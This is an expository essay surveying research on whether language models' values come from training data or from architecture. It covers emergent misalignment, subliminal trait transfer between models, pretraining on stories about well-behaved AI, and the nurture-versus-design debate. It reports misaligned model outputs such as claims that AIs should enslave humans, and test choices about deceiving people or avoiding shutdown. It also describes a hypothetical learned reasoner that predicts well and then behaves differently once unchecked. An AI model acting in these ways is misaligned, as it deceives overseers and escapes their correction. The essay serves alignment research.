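In 2023, however, Shikhar Murty and colleagues found that transformers trained from scratch could also come to follow the nested rule if training continued far beyond the point where scores on ordinary sentences stopped improving. Networks of medium depth did best. The data hadn't changed, so the extra training must have brought out a bias that was already there. Well and colleagues saw the opposite effect, with extra training erasing a useful bias. Anyone designing a curriculum to instil a bias therefore has to decide how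 long to train as well as which examples to show.

### What the transfer costs

Meta-learning reduces the data a network needs for a new task, but it uses a great deal of data beforehand. McCoy and Griffiths's network practised on roughly 2.6 million strings, not counting those used to test the copies, to become about ten times as efficient on languages where the largest training set had 10,000. This is worthwhile only if there are many later tasks or if practice data are easy to produce. Here they were very easy to produce, because a 21-kilobyte program generated all of them. But whoever writes such a program must already know which bias the network needs, and the failure on remainders above 20 shows that meta-learning can fail when the practice tasks don't cover the later ones.

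The experiments suggest that training data can supply a missing bias, within limits. Earlier training has taught networks some nested grammar and some counting, prepared them to learn new characters, and brought quite different architectures to similar scores. But architecture still mattered. GRUs couldn't use the earlier training to count, and LSTMs used it poorly for handwriting. McCoy and Griffiths found their prior harder to instil in transformers than in LSTMs. When the earlier training was a poor match for the later task, performance fell least in networks with suitable built-in assumptions. A curriculum designed to make different architectures agree therefore has to cover the situations where agreement matters, and it may have to differ for each architecture.

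## Do a language model's values follow its training data or its starting point?

Most of those experiments measured accuracy, but two equally accurate models can still give answers that promote different things. Researchers have also compared models' values by training different language models on the same data or the same model on different data. They judge a model's values by its answers to questions, so the results describe what the answers promote, not any motive behind them.

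Many of these experiments use fine-tuning, a short extra stage of training for a model that has already learned from a vast amount of text. The starting point is then the model before fine-tuning. Two such models usually differ in architecture, random initial weights and earlier training data. If they respond differently to the same fine-tuning, we often can't tell which of these differences was responsible.

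### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security flaws and doesn't mention them. The resulting model gave misaligned answers to a set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time, including that AIs should enslave humans. The original model gave none. Betley and colleagues used the term "emergent misalignment" for broadly bad behaviour that results from training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour. It didn't happen when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, so the effect depended less on the code than on what it implied about the assistant. The starting model mattered too, since the rate was about 50% for a later model, GPT-4.1.

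Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, trained 11 models from three families, with 1 billion to 14 billion weights, on three sets of bad advice, about cars, careers and education. Every model became misaligned. OLMo 3 7B had given aligned answers more than 95% of the time, but after training on the career advice, about 45% of its answers were misaligned. The data therefore set the direction of change for all these models. But the models had all learned from broadly similar text, so they may already have shared the associations that led from bad career advice to bad advice on other subjects.

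Paulo and colleagues then estimated how much each example contributed to the misalignment. The simpler of their two methods compares two directions in which training could move the model's weights: one that makes it better at reproducing the example, and one that makes its answers more misaligned. The closer these directions are, the higher the example's influence score. They tested the scores by retraining OLMo without a fifth of the career advice. Removing a random fifth barely changed the misalignment rate. Removing the most influential fifth lowered it to about 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%.

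Different models ranked the examples differently. Rankings from training runs of the same model with different random seeds had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85, where 1 means identical. The correlation between different models' rankings was mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for the car advice, and sometimes negative for the other two sets. Scores from Qwen or Llama models were less useful than OLMo's own for deciding which examples to remove from OLMo's training data. Some of this disagreement may come from errors in the scores. But it seems that models can learn similar bad behaviour from different parts of the same dataset, so removing the harmful examples for one model may not be enough for another.

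### Predicting misalignment from the original model

The starting point also helps to determine which questions draw bad answers. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, gave 822 questions to models before the harmful fine-tuning and recorded the activations, or internal values, that each question produced. They measured how far these were from the average activations for the fine-tuning data. After fine-tuning, questions closer to that average tended to draw more harmful answers. The correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning. They report the layer with the strongest correlation in each case, which makes the average look stronger, though many layers showed the same pattern. The distance depends on both the fine-tuning data and the original model, which determines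 which questions are close to the average.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that activations from before fine-tuning could explain 20% to 50% of the variation between questions in how harmless the later answers were. On individual questions, the correlation between the fine-tuned models' scores and those of the pre-trained model, which had learned to predict text but had not been trained as an assistant, was only about 0.3. Fine-tuning the original model on different bad data did not give nearly the same scores for each question, so the original model alone did not determine the scores.

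They also varied the schedule for the size of the training steps. When one schedule fitted the bad data at least as well as another, its harmlessness score was at most about 4 points higher out of 100 on their larger question sets. This test showed little sign of path dependence, but it covered only one Qwen model and one dataset. The predictions from activations also used only Qwen models. Activations partly reflect the question, so the 20% to 50% doesn't measure the starting point's influence alone.

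### Changing only the form of the data

Li and colleagues also kept the model fixed and rewrote the data without changing their content. In one dataset, the assistant tells a user about an unpopular taste, such as a fondness for recorder solos played out of tune. In the rewritten version, it writes a short program that returns the same sentence. They turned bad medical advice into code in the same way, and insecure code into advice. Misalignment was on average 52.5% lower with the code format than with the advice format. The test questions were conversational, so the advice was closer to them in form.

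Different data can also misalign the same model in different ways internally. From each fine-tuned model, Li and colleagues extracted the kind of direction in activation space that other researchers had used to increase or reduce misalignment. In one OLMo model, the directions for bad medical and bad financial advice were similar, with a cosine of 0.77 (1 means the same direction), while those for medical advice and insecure code were almost unrelated, at −0.04. Removing the medical direction from the model trained on medical advice cut its misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code direction from it raised them to 15.3%.

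A popular explanation of emergent misalignment gives the starting point a larger role. On this view, a model learns to imitate many characters during pre-training, including evil ones, and the bad data merely select one of them. Li and colleagues object that models instructed to act evil don't show the same link with distance. The average correlation was −0.08 for these models, compared with −0.75 for fine-tuned models on the same questions, but individual instructed models varied widely, from −0.66 to 0.69. This result is evidence against a complete switch of character, but fine-tuning could still strengthen a character more in some contexts than in others.

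### Subliminal learning

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues showed that a trait can pass from one model to another through data that seem unrelated to it, which they called subliminal learning. They told a teacher model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They kept only the correctly formatted numbers and fine-tuned a student model on them. When asked for its favourite animal, the student chose owls about 60% of the time, up from 12%. The trait mostly failed to transfer when the teacher and student came from different base models.

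The effect can be large. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on a Qwen model with 7 billion weights, using cats as the preferred animal. The student chose cats in 91.1% of its answers, compared with 3.1% for the original model and 2.9% for a student trained on an unbiased teacher's numbers.

The explanation that Cloud and colleagues proposed uses gradients. Suppose the teacher and student start with the same weights, and a small training step Δ gives the teacher the trait. For some unrelated input, let J be the matrix that shows how much each output changes when each weight changes. The teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about JΔ. One step of gradient training to reduce the squared difference moves the student's weights by

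s = η × JᵀJΔ

where η is the step size. The dot product of the two steps shows whether the student moves in the teacher's direction:

Δ · s = η × ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

A squared length can't be negative, so no input can move the student away from the teacher. If Δ was a gradient step towards the trait, then to a first approximation the student's step also strengthens the trait or leaves it unchanged. A student with different initial weights has a different matrix, so the expression is no longer a squared length and can be positive or negative.

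A network with two adjustable weights, w₁ and w₂, is enough to show this. Both start at 0. The network's preference for owls is w₁ + w₂, and it has an unrelated output, w₁ − 2w₂. The multipliers 1 and −2 are random initial weights that training doesn't change. Training moves both of the teacher's adjustable weights to 0.1, so its preference for owls is 0.2 and its unrelated output is −0.1. Two students then learn to reproduce only the unrelated output, −0.1.

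| Network | Unrelated output | Final w₁ | Final w₂ | Liking for owls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | w₁ − 2w₂ = −0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Student with the teacher's initial weights | w₁ − 2w₂ = −0.1 | −0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Student with other initial weights | 2w₁ + w₂ = −0.1 | −0.04 | −0.02 | −0.06 |

Both students copy the teacher's output perfectly, but one ends up with a slight preference for owls and the other with an aversion to them. If the teacher had a second unrelated output with different multipliers, matching both outputs would force the first student's weights to 0.1 each, so it would have the teacher's full preference for owls.

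Li, Ying and colleagues tested the argument on a small network for recognising handwritten digits, with ten outputs for the digits and some extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to recognise digits. The student learned only to match the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise. A student that shared the teacher's initial weights then recognised 75.16% of real digits. A student with different initial weights scored 9.52%, no better than guessing. Accuracy rose sharply as the number of extra outputs increased from one to about ten, much as the two-weight example suggests.

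The proof covers only a single small step, so it doesn't guarantee the effect once the student's weights have moved, as Kitkana and Arora (2026) point out in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*. In the digit experiment, the student's steps continued to favour the digit task on average, but the effect of each step was weak and noisy.

### How much of the starting point must they share?

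*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) used two families of small language models, Pythia and OLMo, which allowed parts of the starting point to be varied separately. Students learned from number sequences generated by teachers with a favourite animal, while control students learned from numbers generated by an unbiased model. The table shows how often a student gave the animal a higher probability than every control student did, and the median rise in probability in those cases.

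| Teacher and student | Share of runs above every control | Median rise in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia: same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia: same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia: different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia: both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo: same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo: same initial weights, different training text | 37% | 2.1 |
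| OLMo: different initial weights, same training text | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo: both different | 37% | 2.5 |

Transfer therefore doesn't require shared initial weights, but it is much weaker between different models. In OLMo, sharing the training text helped at least as much as sharing the initial weights. Transfer seems to depend on how similar the two networks are when the student starts learning from the teacher, and earlier training data also contribute to that similarity. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after training long enough to harm the student's general language ability.

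The starting point mattered less when the data were more informative. In a second set of experiments, students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word, not just from its numbers. Students that started from the same model as their teacher then had no consistent advantage. The probabilities include one for "bear", even in a text that never mentions bears. Excluding animal names from the training signal sharply reduced transfer. Much of the transfer was therefore closer to ordinary teaching.

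Skills may pass between models less easily than preferences. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher model that was good at counting letters answered unrelated requests. Training on those answers made a student from the same base model better at counting letters, but a student from a different base model scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control.

Researchers also disagree about how robust subliminal learning is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute it to LoRA, a method that uses less compute by freezing the original weights and training a small addition to them. In their experiments, the effect was strongest with medium-sized additions and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues did find transfer when they trained all the weights of a Pythia model, so LoRA can't be the whole explanation.

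Nief and colleagues' other finding may matter more for values. One student learned a habit tied to a context more than a general preference. It mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers about animals when the test began with the same standard instructions as its training data. Without those instructions, it did so in 12.9%, compared with 8.9% for the original model.

### Do more capable models come to prefer the same things?

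Other evidence suggests that models' values converge as the models improve. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked language models which of two outcomes they preferred, and used the answers to estimate how much each model valued each outcome. Their method gives an outcome x an average utility μₓ and a variance σₓ², and assumes that the model prefers x to y with probability

Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

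where Φ turns a number into a probability using the bell curve. More capable models gave more consistent answers, and their estimated utilities were more alike. Mazeika and colleagues suggest overlapping training data as a likely reason.

These estimates depend on how researchers ask the question. Ariba Khan and colleagues (2025) found that models' stated preferences varied a good deal with question format. Mazeika and colleagues had made GPT-4o choose between two options and reported that it valued lives in some countries far above lives in others. When Khan and colleagues also allowed a neutral answer, this difference largely disappeared. The finding of convergence may still hold, but more capable models might just respond to forced choices more similarly.

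Models from different companies also disagree when two good aims conflict. In a 2025 stress test, Jifan Zhang and colleagues wrote more than 300,000 requests that forced a choice between values, such as fairness to customers and a company's profit. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI gave substantially different responses to more than 70,000 of them. Anthropic's models tended to put ethical responsibility first, Google's emphasised emotional depth, and those from OpenAI and xAI favoured efficiency. The researchers designed the requests to be difficult, so these figures don't show how often the models disagree in everyday use.

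Both results can be true. Two models may have more similar utilities because both prefer curing a disease to breaking a cup, and still disagree about whether to be honest or kind. Neither study held the training data or the starting model fixed. Companies train on overlapping text but give their models different instructions about how to behave, so both the similarities and the differences could come from data.

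### Pre-training on text about well-behaved AI

In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested the effect of data much more directly. They trained four versions of a model with 6.9 billion weights on about 550 billion tokens each, changing only the text about AI. For two versions, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes decisions. The AI systems behaved well in one version's documents and badly in the other's.

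They tested the models with two-option questions on matters such as deceiving people or avoiding a shutdown. One set of questions came from articles about AI safety, and the synthetic documents described similar situations. No documents matched the second set, which came from textbooks. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned option.

| Text about AI in the training data | Article questions | Textbook questions |
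|---|---|---|
| As found on the web | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The low score on the textbook questions suggests that the model learned more than the answers to particular situations. Adding good examples also worked better than removing discussion of AI. The added documents often described an AI that considered the harmful option and rejected it. A model trained on little text about such choices may not learn how to evaluate them.

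All four models then went through the same post-training, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned option on 9% of the article questions, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary web text. The model trained on extra text about misbehaving AI also ended up less misaligned than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to target.

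The good examples didn't protect the model from emergent misalignment when it later trained on narrow bad data. Models trained on the good examples also scored 2 to 4 percentage points lower on average on tests of general ability. The experiment shows that data can change a model's stated choices, but it used one architecture and one training run per condition, so it doesn't show that the same data would have the same effect on a very different model. The model also made those choices between two written options, which is very different from acting over days with real tools.

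Stories about well-behaved AI fit two hypotheses. The AI may have good values, or it may be waiting for a chance to misbehave that never comes in the story. Data that fit both hypotheses equally well can't show which is right, as with the two goals in CoinRun. Stories in which the AI has many chances to misbehave safely and never takes them would help, because they are less likely if the AI is only waiting for a chance.

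### The proposal to raise a model

Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025), in *From Model Training to Model Raising*, want to go much further by building values into all the training data from the first token. They would rewrite the text as the experience of a single narrator. For example, the model would learn from an account by someone reading *Moby Dick* instead of from the bare text. Facts about forestry might come from a kind grandfather who also teaches care for the land. The material would progress from simple to complex, as it does for a child, and the narrator would take part in conversations as a student, friend or relative. They expect a model's knowledge and values would then be harder to separate.

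They propose this but report no experiment. They acknowledge that developers would have to choose the values at the start, and that such a model might be harder to adapt to new uses. There is too much text for people to rewrite, so existing language models would have to do it. Subliminal learning makes this riskier, because a model that writes another's training data can pass on traits that no reader would notice in the text, especially if the two models are closely related.

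The results of Tice and colleagues give the proposal only limited support. They show that pre-training data can influence a model's choices after post-training. But the misalignment rate after post-training was 15.2% when the good examples were added only in the final 1% of base training and 13.2% when they were added throughout, so starting from the first token may matter less than Aydin and colleagues expect. Still, adding 1% of synthetic documents is a much smaller change than retelling everything from one point of view, so the main idea of Aydin and colleagues remains untested.

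### When the model's own outputs are the data

During pre-training, a model learns from the same text whatever it predicts. But in reinforcement learning, it learns from rewards for answers it wrote itself, so two models that start alike can end up learning from different data. This matters more as companies use more reinforcement learning. When xAI presented Grok 4 in 2025, it said it had used about as much computing power for reinforcement learning as for pre-training.

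If two copies of learner A from the coin example watch a coin with a heads rate of 0.7, both end up forecasting 0.7. Now suppose that each copy instead generates its own tosses, producing heads with the probability it currently forecasts, and learns from them as if they came from a real coin. If the first toss is heads, its forecast rises from 1/2 to 2/3, which makes further heads more likely. Each copy's forecast eventually settles on a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The two copies end up 1/3 apart on average, although they had the same prior and followed the same rule. Mathematicians call this process Pólya's urn.

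Heads and tails could stand for two tones of voice that earn a language model the same reward. If one tone earned more, training would usually favour it in both copies, so the argument applies mainly to traits that don't affect the reward. An OpenAI employee has said informally that repeating reinforcement learning on the same dataset with a new random seed gives a model a slightly different personality. This fits the argument, though it isn't a measurement.

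Developers often limit this drift by penalising a model for moving too far, in KL divergence, from its starting point. The ideal result is then

P_new(y) ∝ P_start(y) × e^(r(y)/β)

where r(y) is the reward for answer y and β is the strength of the penalty. Tomasz Korbak and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that this has the form of Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior. If two answers earn the same reward, the odds between them stay as they were.

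Suppose one model starts with odds of 3 to 1 for a cautious answer over a bold one, another starts with odds of 1 to 3, and the bold answer gets 1 point more reward. With β = 0.5, the first model ends up giving the cautious answer 29% of the time and the second 4%. With β = 0.1, both almost always give the bold one. A strong enough reward can overcome different starting points, but only for answers it scores differently. Tice and colleagues didn't use this kind of reinforcement learning in their post-training, so their experiment doesn't show whether the effect of their documents would survive it.

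## Does alignment depend on how a mind is built or on how it is raised?

Language models have much in common even before fine-tuning because they all learn from human text. The dispute over whether a good upbringing could make an AI kind predates these models, and was first about machines that might have nothing in common with people. One side holds that an upbringing works only on a mind built to respond to it. The other holds that in a capable learner the data matter more than the design. Each argument depends on an assumption about how learners generalise, and some of these assumptions can be tested.

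### The detached lever

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that people who hope to make an AI kind by giving it loving parents commit what he called the detached lever fallacy. The name comes from a scene in a science-fiction show, in which the heroes pry off the lever that lets an alien ship pass through asteroids and carry it back to their own ship, which can then do the same. A real lever does nothing without the machinery it controls. In Yudkowsky's analogy, loving treatment is the lever, and the machinery is what evolution built into a child's brain.

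The machinery is easy to overlook because every child has it. As a toy model, suppose that

kindness = b × u

where u is the quality of the upbringing, from 0 to 1, and b is 1 for a learner with the machinery and 0 for one without it. Among human children b is always 1, so upbringing accounts for all the differences between them. For a machine with b = 0, no upbringing makes any difference. Watching human families would never reveal this, because b doesn't vary there.

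Yudkowsky also argued that responding to an upbringing takes more machinery than being kind. An animal that grows a thick coat in cold weather needs a way of sensing cold, while an animal whose coat is always thick does not. On this view, a programmer who can't write unconditional kindness certainly can't write kindness that develops in response to loving parents. When the economist Robin Hanson asked whether the grown AI would depend on its environment, Yudkowsky said it would, but in whatever way its programmers had arranged.

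The argument depends on the premise that each response to upbringing requires its own machinery. A reader objected that general abilities can be simpler than special ones. For example, a program that multiplies any two numbers is shorter than one that multiplies every pair except 6 and 13. Likewise, a general learner might respond to its upbringing because it responds to everything. Results from neural networks partly support this, since earlier training has given some of them a bias towards nested grammar that they didn't show when they learned the task from scratch. So data can build some of the machinery, but it is less clear whether it can build the machinery for being kind, as opposed to the machinery for predicting kind people.

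Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made this distinction central when they applied the argument to language models. *Can’t we just train it to act like a human?*, in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that an AI that imitates a drunk person doesn't become drunk. It also cites the Soviet Union's failure to raise perfectly selfless citizens as evidence that human nature limits what teaching can do.

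The Soviet example supports the claim that innate drives can resist a curriculum. But a network without those drives lacks that source of resistance, so it might be easier to shape than a person, though not necessarily into the intended shape. The comparison with drunkenness is also weaker than it looks, because drunkenness is a condition of the body, while kindness consists largely of choices. A system that made a kind person's choices in every situation would be safe enough, whatever went on inside it. The main risk is that imitation might fail in unfamiliar situations. The drunk example shows that this could happen, but the supplement's conclusion that AIs built with current methods will have different values from ours needs much more evidence.

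### "Don't steal" or "don't get caught"?

In an online conversation with Yudkowsky, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander discussed a child whose parents punish it for stealing. The child could learn not to steal, or learn not to get caught. If the parents catch the child every time, both lessons fit every punishment equally well. Alexander asked whether evolution had given children priors that favour the moral lesson, and whether engineers could give an AI the same priors.

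He also suggested how a child might learn the moral rule without innate morality. A five-year-old is bad at stealing and gets caught even when it expects not to. It settles on never stealing, so it doesn't try again when it is older and more skilful. The slot-machine player who never tried the better machine was stuck in the same way. This honesty would be fragile, because it rests on a false prediction that a single successful theft could refute. The honesty of a child who dislikes stealing for its own sake doesn't depend on such a prediction.

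Yudkowsky replied that experiments are evidence against morality being purely learned. For example, people find the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle, easier when it is about catching cheats than when it is about letters and numbers. He thinks human brains come with ready-made parts, and that a good upbringing assembles some of them into a conscience.

Yudkowsky also roughly estimated how much information those parts could contain. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes. If 90% of it does nothing and a tenth of the rest wires the brain, the wiring instructions take up 7.5 megabytes. With so little room, evolution had to reuse what was already there. A brain that predicts other people by imagining itself in their place needs only a small addition to wince when someone else drops a rock on their own foot. Gradient training adjusts far more numbers by a different method, so he doesn't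 expect it to reach the same solution.

A learner without human instincts could still predict people very well. The 7.5 megabytes of wiring instructions it lacks amount to 60 million bits, so an ideal learner that gave the right instructions a prior weight of 2^−60,000,000 would lose at most about 42 million nats compared with one that had them built in. Over ten trillion words of text, that is 0.000004 nats per word. This bound covers only prediction, and a learner could predict exactly when people will wince without treating anyone's pain as bad.

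Yudkowsky's conclusion requires that only a process much like evolution leads to values like ours. Human history shows that such a process can produce them, but it doesn't rule out others. He has a better reply to Alexander's suggestion that engineers give an AI the brain's structure and a child's experience. A child's experience doesn't come with target answers, which gradient training needs, so someone would have to decide what counts as an error or a reward. Alexander accepted that he had been confusing two kinds of learning. In people, evolution and childhood shape the brain at different times and by different methods, while a network's training has to do both jobs.

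### Drives and experience

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks that an AI would need both the right drives and the right experience. He studies a hypothetical AI that learns the way he believes the brain does. On his account, most of the brain's knowledge and habits are learned from scratch, while the hypothalamus and brainstem provide innate drives that reward some thoughts and actions over others. In an AI, drives like these would be part of the architecture. Byrnes points out that people have raised wolves and chimpanzees like children, with love and firm rules, and that some of these attempts ended in terrible injuries. Those animals' brains are far more like ours than any computer program is, so this is good evidence that a loving home isn't enough.

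He sees two ways to build such an AI safely, and recommends research on both because neither is known to work. Developers could try to control its goals directly. Or they could work out how human social instincts operate and build them into the AI, perhaps with less spite and more compassion, then give it suitable experience. A machine with an imperfect copy of those instincts and no human body or childhood would still differ from any person, so developers couldn't just assume that it would grow up as people do.

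Byrnes thinks that raising an AI with the right instincts in a loving family would probably work but may be impractical. If the AI could think a thousand times faster than a person, it could have 20 years of experience in about a week. If it also needed 5,000 hours of live conversation, that would take 30 weeks, unless many copies talked to people in parallel. Developers who skipped the family would finish much sooner. Byrnes suggests that the AI might instead learn mostly by watching videos of people, with labels marking which of them deserve admiration.

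Byrnes also draws on research into human heredity. In *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL* (2023), he accepts that genes predict adult personality fairly well, and that parenting has little lasting effect on it except in cases such as severe abuse. This might seem to conflict with his view that people learn their goals from rewards. He argues that it follows from that view, for two reasons:

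- People go on learning after they leave home. They try different jobs, friends and places, and settle into whatever their own brain finds rewarding. Those internal rewards differ between people partly because of their genes.
- Parents never controlled the rewards in the first place. A child might enjoy a defiant thought 3,000 times a day, while praise comes a few times a day and may not even be welcome.

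Moore and Shenk (2016) explain that heritability divides up the variation in a trait across a population and doesn't describe what causes the trait in any individual. In the toy model, where kindness equals b × u, the heritability of kindness is zero if every child has b = 1 and upbringings differ, and 100% if every upbringing is equally good and b differs between children. Twin and adoption studies, which Byrnes reviews in *Heritability* (2025), compare people who all have human brains and mostly grew up in ordinary homes, so we can't learn from them how a machine without human drives would respond to a curriculum unlike any home.

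Unlike parents, developers can also set the reward, choose every training example, look for patterns in the network's internal activity and stop the learning altogether. The weak effect of parenting on children is therefore poor evidence that a curriculum would have a weak effect on a network.

A narrower conclusion carries over. If an AI keeps learning from an internal reward after its release, that reward may matter more in the long run than anything it learned earlier. Even then, later experience erases an early lesson only if it penalises that lesson. The two simple networks that predicted rewards in CoinRun kept valuing the coin and the wall differently because the ordinary levels never penalised the difference. Byrnes notes that childhood accents and some phobias last, and that an AI might take irreversible actions or rewrite itself before its early training had worn off. He therefore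 still thinks an AI's "childhood" is worth designing carefully.

### The case for upbringing

Scott Viteri argued in 2023 that nurture matters more than nature for a sufficiently capable AI. He counted transistors, gradient descent and the transformer design as nature, and the training data and training procedure as nurture. Part of his disagreement with Byrnes comes from where he drew this line, because a training procedure includes the choice of what to reward, which Byrnes counts among the innate drives.

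Byrnes pressed this point in the comments. He imagined a robot that wanders around a loving family's house until it finds a chessboard, then spends ten years playing chess against itself. It has the same surroundings as a child but learns only chess. He also imagined an exact artificial copy of a sociopath's brain growing up in a good home, and expected it to become an adult sociopath. Viteri replied that he was talking about a narrower range of designs, mainly ones that learn by prediction, and later added that programmers must shape how the AI interacts with the world, though perhaps only lightly. This considerable concession limits his claim to one family of learners, for which data may well matter more than the remaining differences in design.

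Within that family, Viteri's main evidence was the success of deep learning. Methods that learn almost everything from data have repeatedly beaten methods that rely on hand-built knowledge. Reading about ancient Rome is a better way to predict what a language model will write about it than studying the model's weights. He also doubted that two architectures trained to the same average loss would behave very differently. James Betker later made a similar claim, that the dataset determines the model.

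All of this evidence is about prediction, and even there it is limited, since networks with nearly equal test scores have differed widely on unusual sentences. To reach a conclusion about values, Viteri also had to argue that values are built out of concepts, so if capable minds converge on the same concepts, their values should converge too. But people with opposite goals can need the same concept, as when someone who wants to comfort people and someone who wants to torment them both need an accurate concept of suffering.

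Byrnes used the sentence "I'm hungry" to illustrate how a predictor's output can differ from what a person means by the same words. A child says it when hungry, but a system trained only to predict what people say will produce it when a person would probably say it, whatever the system's own needs are. Even if the system had an internal hunger signal, training would teach it to ignore that signal if it didn't improve predictions.

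Training a system to predict well does not make it want an easily predictable world. Suppose that in the training text, the letter A is followed by B and ten random letters 99.9% of the time, and by a very long run of Cs the rest of the time. A system that wanted easy predictions would write C after A, because the run of Cs is easier to predict than random letters. A trained predictor instead gives B a probability of 99.9%. Viteri agreed about ordinary predictors, but said he had in mind a system that also learned from the results of its own actions. What that system came to want would depend on how its designers connected its actions to its training.

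Viteri also argued that if octopuses built large neural networks, they would first have needed computers, factories and worldwide trade, and therefore a great deal of trust. He expected such a civilisation to have fairly human values. This assumes that large-scale cooperation leads to kindness towards outsiders, which he said he had yet to show. He also thought that the pressures to cooperate would mostly act on AI too late, after it had become powerful enough to destroy people. So he, too, wanted researchers to work on alignment, which he compared to being good parents.

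If a system does whatever it predicts a decent person would do, accurate predictions are enough to make it behave decently, whatever its private goals. This is the best argument that prediction can lead to safe behaviour, but it holds only while the predictions stay accurate, and small errors add up over many actions. The system's own mistakes can also lead it into situations that no person in its data faced. And developers usually train language models further with rewards, after which the models no longer purely imitate people.

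### Choosing the bias deliberately

Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, proposed in 2020 that developers choose the prior instead of accepting the one a network happens to have. He argued that fitting a network to data implicitly uses a prior quite different from a thoughtful person's, and that this could be dangerous as well as inefficient.

The danger is that a learner with a poor prior may find a better one among its own hypotheses. Christiano imagined a programming language in which every character must be written ten times. A 5,000-character program would then take 50,000 characters. But if 1,000 characters are enough to define a better language, the learner can write that definition in 10,000 characters and the program in 5,000 more. The shortest explanation of the data therefore starts by defining a better language. In a large network, the equivalent of that language might be a reasoning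 process with goals of its own. It could predict well while that served its goals, then behave differently once nobody could check its predictions. Christiano considered this a serious problem in theory but was unsure how much it would matter in practice.

His remedy was to have the learner generalise as people would if they could absorb all the data. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* explains it with photographs of dogs. In the labelled photographs, every husky is standing on snow. In the new, unlabelled ones, some are on grass. "A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" and "a husky is any picture with a white lower half" fit the labelled photographs equally well, and a network may well pick up the second. The proposed method has five steps:

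1. Generate many possible sets of written instructions, z, for labelling the dogs.
2. Ask people how plausible some of these instructions are, and train a model to predict their answers.
3. Ask people how likely each label is for some of the photographs if a given z is correct, and train a second model to predict those answers.
4. Search for the z that scores best on the labelled photographs.
5. Give that z to people, have them label a sample of the new photographs, and train a final network on their labels.

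The score in step 4 is the logarithm of the posterior probability, apart from a constant:

score(z) = log Prior(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z)

where the sum runs over the labelled photographs x and their labels y. The sum is the same for both descriptions of a husky, so if people consider the fluffy dog 10,000 times as plausible as the white lower half, it wins by ln(10,000), or 9.2. The final network has to label only photographs like those it trained on, because people did the generalising from snow to grass.

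The main difficulty is choosing a form for z. It has to contain everything a network could learn from the data, but people must be able to understand it and a computer must be able to search for it efficiently. Written instructions may be enough for identifying dogs, but people can't easily put into words everything a network learns about how proteins fold. Alternatively, z could be a network with notes on what each part detects, but the notes would have to be true. Labeling a snow detector as a husky detector would fit the training photographs just as well, so people would have to notice that it ignores ears and fur. Christiano hoped that AI assistants could help people handle a very large z, but he later became less optimistic about compressing it. He thought z might have to look much like the network's own weights to compete with ordinary training.

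Even a successful version wouldn't rule out rare failures. Suppose the final network trains on a million answers and then gives ten million more, and each answer has a one in ten million chance of being catastrophic. The network has about a 90% chance of getting through training without a catastrophe, and a 63% chance of causing at least one afterwards. Christiano agreed that developers would need other methods to handle rare failures.

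On this proposal, both sides of the dispute are partly right. The bias matters, but people may be able to supply it through training instead of building it in. Meta-learning has already done this for much simpler biases. Christiano's version also assumes that human judgements of plausibility are a good guide in unfamiliar cases, which is much safer to assume about dogs than about the plans of a system that knows more than we do.

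### Teaching the reasons

AI companies now try a less formal approach and explain to their models why they should behave in certain ways. In January 2026, Anthropic replaced the list of separate principles it had used for its Claude models with a long constitution that gives reasons. *Claude's new constitution* describes how Anthropic uses this document at several stages of training. Claude writes training data based on it, including explanations of the constitution, conversations where it might apply, answers that fit it, and rankings of possible answers.

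*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) argues that good judgement and a few well-understood rules tend to generalise better than unexplained rules. For example, a model trained always to recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional, even when this doesn't help the person, might conclude that it cares more about protecting itself than about the people it talks to, and then act accordingly elsewhere. The experiments in which training on narrow bad advice led to broad misbehaviour make this worry credible. They are weaker evidence that explaining rules is the remedy, because they don't show that giving a model a reason makes it learn the intended lesson.

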